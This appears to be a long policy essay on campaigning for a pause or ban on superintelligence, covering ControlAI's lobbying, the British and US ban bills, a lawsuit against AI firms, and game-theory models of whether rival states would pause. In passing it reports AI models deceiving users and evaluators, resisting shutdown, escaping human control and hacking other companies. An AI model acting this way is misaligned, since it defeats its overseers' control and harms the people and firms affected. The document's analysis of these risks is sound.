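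A disaster could change priorities much faster. Greg Jensen, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, told Bloomberg that history suggests governments will do nothing until AI starts killing people. He thought it would be much better to act before then, but a campaigner could use the same prediction to justify saving money and credibility until a disaster happens. Waiting would be risky because it would work only if the first AI disaster were bad enough to frighten governments, left them in charge, and came before a system that nobody could stop.

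The attention might also be brief. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's biggest problem. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that the figure was below 1% by August 2026. But the United States had invaded Afghanistan within a month of the attacks, with 92% of Americans in support. A short period of alarm can have enormous consequences, wise or not, if a government already knows what it wants to do.

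Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign has a 5% chance of winning a moratorium now and a 10% chance in two years. If campaigners get only one attempt, they should wait, unless they think there is at least a 50% chance that a dangerous system will arrive in the meantime. Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% for the whole decade, which leaves open how likely it is within two years. Coxon told the BBC that the worst case was two years away, but he did not say it was the most likely case.

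In practice campaigners can try now and try again later. If the early attempt does no damage, the combined chance of success is 14.5%, compared with 10% from waiting. Waiting is better only if the early attempt damages credibility enough to cut the later chance of success roughly in half, to below about 5.3%. The letters of 2023 do not seem to have done that. No catastrophe followed them and extinction concern fell for a while, but in 2026 liberals were more worried than before and conservatives about as worried. The calculation leaves out the research hours that an early campaign uses up, which matter more when the campaigners are also good researchers.

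An early campaign might also have kept the subject out of party politics. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more concerned about extinction than liberals, and a politician of either party could have taken up the issue without annoying supporters. By September 2026 concern among liberals was 17 points higher. Campaigners who had waited for a more receptive public would have found one only on the left. Conservatives were no more worried than three years earlier, and a president from their own side was calling the danger a hoax.

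Some early work can aim at officials and AI researchers rather than the general public, which forgets quickly and has other worries. They are a much smaller audience and think about the subject for a living. An official who already has a draft treaty or a procedure for halting a training run can use it when an incident or a resignation suddenly makes voters pay attention. Quiet technical work also helps, because a researcher who has spent years testing models can explain what went wrong in an incident, and a legislator has good reason to listen. The insiders who spoke in September had that kind of standing, and Sanders and Casar already had a bill on the way.

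## Lawmakers and the bills to ban superintelligence

Officials matter to a campaign for delay because they can impose one. But reports of political progress often mix up signatures, bills and laws. A lawmaker's signature on a statement binds nobody. A bill puts the demand into legal text, but almost any member of a parliament can introduce one. To become law, it needs a majority and, in practice, usually a government or president who will accept it. Even a law delays AI only if the relevant developers have to obey it. By early December 2026, campaigners had collected signatures from more than a hundred British lawmakers, and bills to ban superintelligence had been introduced in the British Parliament and the US Congress. Neither bill had become law or delayed any training runs.

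### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit founded by Andrea Miotti, tries to meet as many lawmakers as it can, explain the risk of extinction from AI and ask each one to take a public position. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes doing this in Britain, where she started with no contacts in Parliament. Many politicians are surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive users or resist being shut down, no engineer programmed them to do so. The staff also suggest a next step, which García Martínez learned to bring up early after one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what to do about it all.

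British lawmakers sign a three-paragraph statement saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In it, they also call superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The statement contains no call for a ban or delay.

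Staffers and members of parliament (MPs) who saw the statement early told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 people had signed it. This is much better evidence that politicians will tolerate a blunt warning than Soares's dinner story is. However, the signatories agreed only that experts had said something alarming and that the government should do what it had already promised. Soares would dislike so small a request, but combining it with a blunt warning evidently works as a way of collecting signatures. In Canada, where ControlAI started later, its *Campaign Statement* calls outright for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, and the Bloc Québécois supports the statement on behalf of its MPs.

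García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to staff alone. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 signatories and more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. Of the signatories, 93 were at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the signatories probably agreed beforehand or signed without a meeting. lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, as they disclose in the post.

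They compare ControlAI's campaign with eight others and find it among the fastest. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, whereas Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year. The gap narrows slightly if ControlAI's count starts in September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began. But Zero Hour's supporters had to endorse a particular bill, which is a bigger commitment. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got 412 MPs to sign a motion, and its climate law passed within three and a half years. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs as part of that campaign, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

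ControlAI has also tried to reach the public. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) lists 14 videos made by January 2026 with online creators whose channels have more than 20 million subscribers combined, though many of those subscribers will not have watched the videos. ControlAI now presents work with journalists and creators as one of its main activities. The report also says that over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used ControlAI's tools to send lawmakers more than 160,000 messages, about five each.

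Messages from constituents have produced few signatures. The forum post attributes 5 to 10 signatories to more than 10,000 British emails, while a briefing wins over about half the politicians who attend. But a politician who signs after a briefing has no particular reason to rebel against party leaders in a vote. Messages from thousands of voters would provide a reason, so the videos could matter more for passing a law than for recruiting supporters.

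The 93 signatories at Westminster were split almost evenly between the two chambers, so about 7% of the 650 MPs had signed. Ministers decide most of what becomes law in Britain, and ControlAI has had little access to them. In government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The extinction argument has so far persuaded backbenchers, who can embarrass a government but usually cannot pass laws it opposes.

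### Alex Sobel's bill

ControlAI's supporters in Parliament began with questions and debates. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its help (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the amendment as a last-resort power for ministers to shut down data centres in an emergency. The government later rejected a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

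On 8 September Sobel introduced a much stronger bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had written. ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it is able to overpower or get round the government, armed forces, police and intelligence services. The definition does not measure intelligence. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the system to be destroyed.

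The draft would affect AI development well before anyone built a superintelligence. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology such as weapons. If their work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume a substantial risk that they were helping to create superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developers had ignored the risk or gone ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. Because frontier models tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming, a strict minister could use these rules to stop most frontier training in Britain. Letting AI systems do AI research without human approval at each main stage would carry the same penalties as building a superintelligence.

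Sobel argued for the bill mostly on national security grounds. He told the Commons that superintelligence would be like a rogue power stationed inside the country's data centres. ControlAI's campaign is about extinction, but a court can more easily decide whether a system could defeat the police than whether it could kill everyone. The national security argument may also appeal to MPs who would feel foolish talking about human extinction.

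On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from several parties. Their signatures mean more than those ControlAI collects at briefings, because these lawmakers endorsed a ban. The government had already refused, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

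Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and the government seldom supports them. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a coming debate as the first of its kind, so MPs had presumably not discussed Sobel's bill at any length.

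By the end of November Burnham had moved partway toward what the lawmakers wanted. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI and plans for an international "Manchester Compact", which would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit, but would not halt anything. Burnham also promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, as the 70 lawmakers had wanted. But he had other reasons to act. The government's AI Security Institute had warned him about AI systems that improve themselves, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that hackers had just attacked the welfare department, apparently with AI tools. It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed.

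### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. ControlAI advised on this bill too, according to a TIME article quoted in RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026).

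Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early one-page summary, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The early definition could therefore have permanently banned a product that had just gone on sale. By the time they introduced the bill, the sponsors had narrowed the definition, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, to a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A system would also count if it could destroy or disempower humanity, even if it was worse than people at most other things.

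The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also ban systems with what it calls precursor characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The scope of that second ban would depend heavily on how regulators interpret "deceive", since researchers have already caught existing models deceiving their evaluators in tests.

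Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would impose a moratorium on other advanced systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the main threshold in the House version as 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, a figure the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above this level in 2023, so the moratorium would cover the leading companies' current models. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not already released. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get federal approval before release.

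The moratorium has no fixed length. Congress would have to fund the department, the president would have to nominate someone to lead it, and staff would have to write rules that could survive a legal challenge. This could easily take more than a year. Some quiet technical work would also stop, because alignment researchers often fine-tune a model to see whether a safety method changes its behaviour. Unless the final text exempts them, they could study finished models during the pause but not train safer versions of the most capable ones, which would waste part of the time the bill is meant to provide.

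Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The Standard also mentions ten-year bans from the AI industry. These penalties only work against people American courts can reach, so the bill directs the government to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The domestic moratorium would not depend on an agreement. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, had objected to this.

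Sanders calls AI an existential threat, but he and Casar also give other reasons for banning superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, gives much more space to models that had escaped human control and hacked other companies, and to AI that can design new viruses, than to extinction. It also quotes OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promising in earlier years to stop if their technology outpaced their safeguards. Sanders has separately mentioned a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl and dangers to democracy and the financial system. MIRI's Gretta Duleba expected strong laws only from lawmakers convinced of the extinction risk. Sanders and Casar have written a strong bill while giving several other reasons for it, though it is unclear whether it can pass on those grounds.

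### Support and prospects

The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it. Common Dreams reports majority support among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%). The firm released these figures on 9 September, one day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the resignation cannot have influenced many of the answers. If the firm began polling after the sponsors' announcement, it did all the interviews between 3 and 9 September.

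Common Dreams doesn't give those dates or the exact question, and describes the proposal only as a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The wording could make a big difference, as it probably did in Public First's poll a week later, which found only 48% for a pause. A respondent who hears that a pause will last "until there are safety rules" may expect it to take a few months, and one who hears about prison sentences or a Chinese lead may answer differently. The poll is good evidence that the idea sounds reasonable to most voters of both parties, but weak evidence of how many would still support it after a well-funded campaign against it.

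Sanders introduced the Senate bill (S. 5493) on 23 September and Casar the House bill (H.R. 10538) the next day, with Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona among the original sponsors. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the legislation, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Congress where Republicans had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

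Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if the party won Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and Ansari called for a pause and a ban on "day 1". Both bills were still in committee and will lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

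After that, Democratic committee chairs could hold hearings and perhaps a vote in the House. In the Senate, opponents could block the bill unless 60 senators voted to proceed. President Trump, who says he wants to encourage superintelligence, could then veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. Unless Trump changes his mind, or a disaster changes the minds of many Republicans, the ban has very little chance of becoming law before he leaves office in January 2029.

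Landes also warns against reading the November results as a vote on superintelligence. Voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres, but mostly because of local costs and nuisance. A newly elected Democrat who campaigned on those issues has made no promises to voters about extinction.

### Milder proposals and the radical flank effect

Other proposals would regulate frontier AI without stopping it. In June, before the summer's incidents, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which includes a section on governing frontier AI. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require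 outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. They also disliked a clause overriding some state laws, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite that clause.

In November Dario Amodei outlined more demanding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

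| Proposal | What developers would have to stop | Stage reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development until a new department has staff and rules | In committee |
| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence and largely autonomous AI research, within Britain | Introduced without government support |
| Amodei's outline | Training that the government judges too risky, and the use of a much stronger model in AI research for perhaps 60 to 90 days | An essay |
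| Anthropic's bill | A model that a court finds to be an imminent catastrophic risk | A leaked draft under revision |

Amodei's waiting period is also a delay, though a short one. On the strictest version of the break-even calculation, a 90-day wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points. The wait would also come at the most useful time, when a powerful new model is available to test. Miotti claims in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat. But a slowdown gives researchers more time, so this is false unless that time is certain to be useless.

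The radical flank effect is the change in support for a moderate demand caused by an extreme one. A senator who once thought compulsory testing was extreme may see it as a sensible compromise next to a bill with 20-year prison sentences, and AI companies may accept testing to avoid something worse. But the effect can also reduce support, for instance if opponents persuade the same senator that testing is the first step towards a ban. Activists who might have worked for a testing law may also decide that it isn't worth their time.

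Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI reacted as the favourable version predicts. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but did not endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach". A moderate can say this more easily when someone else has made the extreme demand. But his statement doesn't show whether legislators found him more persuasive because of that demand, and the effect depends on whether they did.

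Amodei's outline was stronger than the bill his company had circulated a few weeks earlier. The ban might have made a stronger proposal seem safe to publish, but criticism of the leaked bill is an obvious alternative explanation, and Amodei had already been calling for a slowdown since September. The ban cannot have prompted Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which came first. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions ten House members from both parties who cited the escapes of AI agents when they asked their leaders in early September to speed up AI oversight bills.

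Comparing support for a testing law before and after the ban was announced would be misleading, because Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first call for a slowdown came within ten days of the announcement. Pollsters could isolate the ban's effect by telling a randomly chosen half of respondents about the Sanders and Casar bill before describing a testing law to everyone. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference in support of about 4 or 5 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. If support were higher among those told about the ban, the ban would be helping its moderate rivals, at least with the public.

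Congress will provide other evidence in 2027. The evidence would favour the ban if Republicans who had ignored earlier testing bills began to sponsor them as an alternative to a ban, or if companies made concessions in negotiations and cited the ban as their reason. It would count against the ban if sponsors abandoned a testing bill because colleagues had begun to associate it with Sanders. Records of who joined or left each bill, and when, would be more informative than speeches, because nearly every politician who supports a moderate law will call it a middle way.

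### The lawsuit of November 2026

Courts can also delay AI development, without a majority in Congress. On 12 November several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

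The warnings are useful evidence, because a company cannot easily tell a judge that extinction is science fiction when its chief executive has signed a statement comparing the risk to nuclear war. But the plaintiffs must also show that developing AI is an unlawful or unfair business practice now. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs generally must have lost money or property because of the practice, and a possible future extinction has not caused such a loss. Incidents in which models broke into other companies' systems may give them a better argument, though the hacked companies would be more natural plaintiffs.

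Even an unsuccessful lawsuit, if it gets far enough, could force companies to hand over internal documents about risk that legislators could use. It could also make executives more careful about what they say. Campaigners have relied heavily on company leaders and staff who admit the danger, from ControlAI's statement to the Sanders and Casar bill. If such admissions become grounds for a court order, company lawyers will probably advise against making more.

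## A model of when rival governments would agree to stop

A ban passed in Washington or London would not bind developers in China. Many critics therefore think campaigning for a moratorium is useless. They argue that each government gains by racing whatever its rival does, however much its citizens fear superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that the Chinese company Alibaba was putting over $53 billion into a plan for reaching superintelligence.

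*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this objection with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It concludes that the objection holds only while governments think losing control of AI would do little harm compared with the gains from winning the race. Once they think the harm would be great enough, each country does best by pausing, provided the other pauses too.

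Two of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, hold posts at the Future of Life Institute. Anyone can check the algebra, so the affiliation matters more in judging the group's assumptions and its evidence that concern is rising. Some of that evidence comes from the institute's own open letter and polling.

### How the model works

Two countries each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and one of them then gets there first. If the winner raced, it may lose control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both. Five quantities determine each country's best choice:

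- *C* is the perceived cost of losing control, on a scale where winning safely counts as 1.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A country that loses the race safely gets 1 − *W*.
- Δ is the capability gap, which is zero for equal rivals.
- σ is technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, and σ only sets how far luck can outweigh the capability gap.
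- *s* is the safety level, the chance that a winner keeps control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

If *W* is 1, a safe defeat counts as 0 and a catastrophe as −*C*. A government with a *C* of 2 thinks going from defeat to catastrophe is twice as bad as going from victory to defeat. A government that thinks living under its rival would be as bad as human extinction has a *C* of 0.

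The 15% risk from racing is a judgement by Roussel and colleagues, based on surveys of AI researchers. They set it above the usual median forecast for extinction because 38% to 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of a similarly grave disaster.

The model's results fall into four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In Trust, each country pauses if it is confident that the other will, but races if it expects the other to race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, which requires a large capability gap, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

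### How much concern a pause requires

Let *r* be the chance that a country's rival wins when both make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, which represents the speed gained by racing. A country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ [*W* × *r* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) − 1,

and to pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ [*s* × *W* × *r* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) − 1.

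For equal rivals, *r* is 0.5. If *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *s* = 0.85, then *B* is 1.5 and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

They are so far apart because pausing alone cuts a country's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, since the rival keeps racing and will probably win. If both pause, the risk disappears.

The thresholds change considerably with the other quantities:

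| Situation | Pauses if the other pauses, once *C* exceeds | Pauses even if the other races, once *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0 (always pauses) | 1.4 |
| Laggard in the same race | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When *W* is 0.7, the loser still gets 30% of the value of a safe win, perhaps because it can use medicines that the winner develops. That halves the concern needed for a joint pause, so a credible promise to share the benefits could achieve part of what a campaign would.

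Uncertainty matters even more for a country considering pausing alone. This is a problem for campaigners who expect AI progress to persuade governments. Better systems may raise *C*, but they may also make governments more certain about who will win, which lowers σ and makes racing more attractive. If σ fell to 0.05, equal rivals would need a *C* of about 2.2 to pause together and about 53 for one to pause alone.

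### Trust and verification

In the table's top row, equal rivals are in Trust for any *C* between 1.6 and 8.9. Moderate persuasion on both sides makes a joint halt stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. But a joint race is also stable, so two governments that both want to stop may keep racing because each expects the other to keep racing.

Under the model's payoffs, a country with a *C* of 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. That threshold falls to about 48% at a *C* of 3 and about 20% at 5. If both governments have a *C* of 3 but each is only 30% sure that the other will pause, both will race. Campaigners could get them to pause by raising *C* to about 4.1. Engineers could do it through quiet technical work, by designing inspections good enough to raise each side's confidence above 48%.

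In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) make the same argument without these numbers. They say a race would be so dangerous for both countries that even far from perfect verification could allow cooperation. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that a rival could observe from outside, and they suggest whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls on chips as further checks.

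Katzke and Futerman also discuss why countries sign so few arms control treaties. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm compliance without seeing so much that the inspected country becomes easier to attack. They think this problem is manageable for superintelligence because a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI development and would not yet be part of the economy. That argument was more convincing in December 2024, when they wrote it. Companies now build their most capable models for paying customers, and an inspector could struggle to tell whether a large training run was for a commercial product or a step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would also be harder if developers spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

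Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out another difficulty in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Governments can count planes and missiles, but their measures of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often mistaken. Leonard Dung also worked on the Roussel model.

### The assumptions

The word "pause" is misleading here, because in the formulas one country still gets superintelligence after a joint pause, and without any risk. Under a moratorium of the kind Sanders and Casar propose, neither country would get it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, models a real halt, in which nothing changes if both countries stop, and a country that cheats wins unopposed unless it loses control. A country gains by cheating unless the chance of doom times its harm exceeds the chance of victory times its benefit. If doom is nine times as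 bad as victory is good, a halt is stable whenever the chance of doom is above 10%.

At a 15% risk, doom has to be about 5.7 times as bad. The post measures gains and losses from the present, while Roussel and colleagues measure them from total defeat. For someone who places the present halfway between defeat and victory, 5.7 on the post's scale corresponds to a *C* of about 2.3, compared with 1.6 for equal rivals in the original model. A real halt therefore takes more persuasion, but not vastly more. The required *C* also rises if pausing doesn't make superintelligence perfectly safe. With a remaining risk of 5% and the same speed advantage for cheats, equal rivals would need a *C* of about 2.7.

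Roussel and colleagues also hold the probability of catastrophe at 15% and vary only how bad it would be. Most campaigners argue about the probability instead, because many officials doubt that extinction could happen, and hardly any need to be told it would be bad. If a government thinks racing carries only a 5% risk, its threshold for a joint pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9, even though the model also assumes that it gains less speed by taking the smaller risk. By the same calculation, safety research that actually cut the risk of racing to 5% would make a joint pause harder to sustain, though also less necessary.

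Roussel and colleagues base their claim that perceived cost is rising mainly on the open letters and polls of 2023 and the government measures that followed. The polls measured whether people were worried or saw a risk, which is weak evidence of how they would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by China. Concern about extinction fell the following year, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the measures Roussel and colleagues cite, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

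The decision-maker's perception matters most. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not single actors and that a ruling party may care more about the next election than about a danger ten years away. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that leaders may also hope AI will save them from old age.

Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a pause. They assume that the race ends when somebody wins, but the loser might go on to build its own, less safe system.

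### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

The belief that rivalry makes persuasion pointless usually rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as depending on its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Both countries in the model inevitably cut safety to the minimum, and concern about extinction can't change that result because the formula has no term for catastrophe.

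*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, does include catastrophe. In its model, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. *A* is the payoff for reaching artificial general intelligence first, *B* is the payoff for reaching it second, *x* is the chance that a country developing at normal speed beats an accelerating one, and *c* is the expected harm that acceleration causes to both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If *c* is greater, it is a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable, much like Trust.

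Despite their paper's title, Abraham and colleagues agree with Roussel and colleagues that enough fear of catastrophe turns the dilemma into a problem of trust. They differ about whether a country would ever hold back alone. In the RAND model, one accelerating country is enough to impose the full harm on both, so a country gains nothing by holding back while its rival races. In the Roussel model, a careful country may still win and prevent the disaster, so a very worried one would pause by itself.

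Abraham and colleagues also examine a race over many rounds, with AGI possibly arriving in any of them. Cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in a given round and careful development brings large benefits before then. As AGI gets closer, the threat of future retaliation becomes a weaker deterrent, which is a reason to seek an agreement early. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds, by contrast, that repetition worsens the rivalry between the United States and China, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only when it includes existential risks that accumulate.

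*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how accumulating risk can favour safe development. Two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each, while two who never do expect 68 before accounting for the chance of losing everything. Safe development is therefore better for both once that chance exceeds about 13%, but unsafe development still earns more points in every round.

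Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a much more damaging argument against persuasion. Tan considers the end of a race, when each country must either deploy AGI or let its rival deploy it. The risk of catastrophe is the same either way and falls on both countries, so it cancels out of the comparison. Suppose building the system costs 10, the system has an 85% chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing. A country then deploys as soon as the prize is worth about 11.8. If the risk of a catastrophic loss of 100 is counted, deployment is worthwhile only for a prize above 29.4. A loss of 1,000 raises that threshold to 188, but the country still deploys at 11.8.

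This result depends on assuming that somebody will deploy. If both countries held back, there would be no catastrophe, and its harm would no longer cancel out. Tan makes this point when comparing the paper with the RAND model, which describes the choice before a race begins. Campaigners can reasonably conclude that fear of extinction is more useful early on than near the end of a race.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a race. In Tan's model, a country that considers its own developers safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, and this "saviour premium" grows with the loss a catastrophe would cause. In the example above, where that loss is 100, a country that thinks its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance would deploy however small the prize. An American who hears that superintelligence could kill everyone, and already thinks Chinese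 developers are reckless, may well want America to hurry.

### If only one country is persuaded

Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same *C* and leave differing beliefs for later work, but their thresholds apply to each country separately. Suppose the two are equal rivals and a campaign raises America's *C* to 5 while China's stays at 1. China races whatever America does. America would pause if China did, but not alone, so it races too and the campaign doesn't change the outcome.

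Persuading only one government achieves much more if its country is clearly ahead. A leader with an 88% chance of winning would pause alone at any *C* above 1.4. If the laggard kept racing, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 15% to about 5.7%, and the leader would still have a 62% chance of winning. President Trump draws the opposite conclusion from America's lead. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, he said that the United States was at least a year ahead and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

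Each government also has to believe that the other is really afraid. Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown that month was a poor signal of fear, because he also wanted to keep America's lead and tighten controls on chip exports to China. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fear-mongering". The state-backed Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the analyst Lian Jye Su says Beijing is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

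Chinese officials do take the danger seriously, at least in public. The day after the "fear-mongering" remark, the same spokesman called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). In November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). That same week Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", while his government made it harder for Chinese companies to use American AI chips abroad, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

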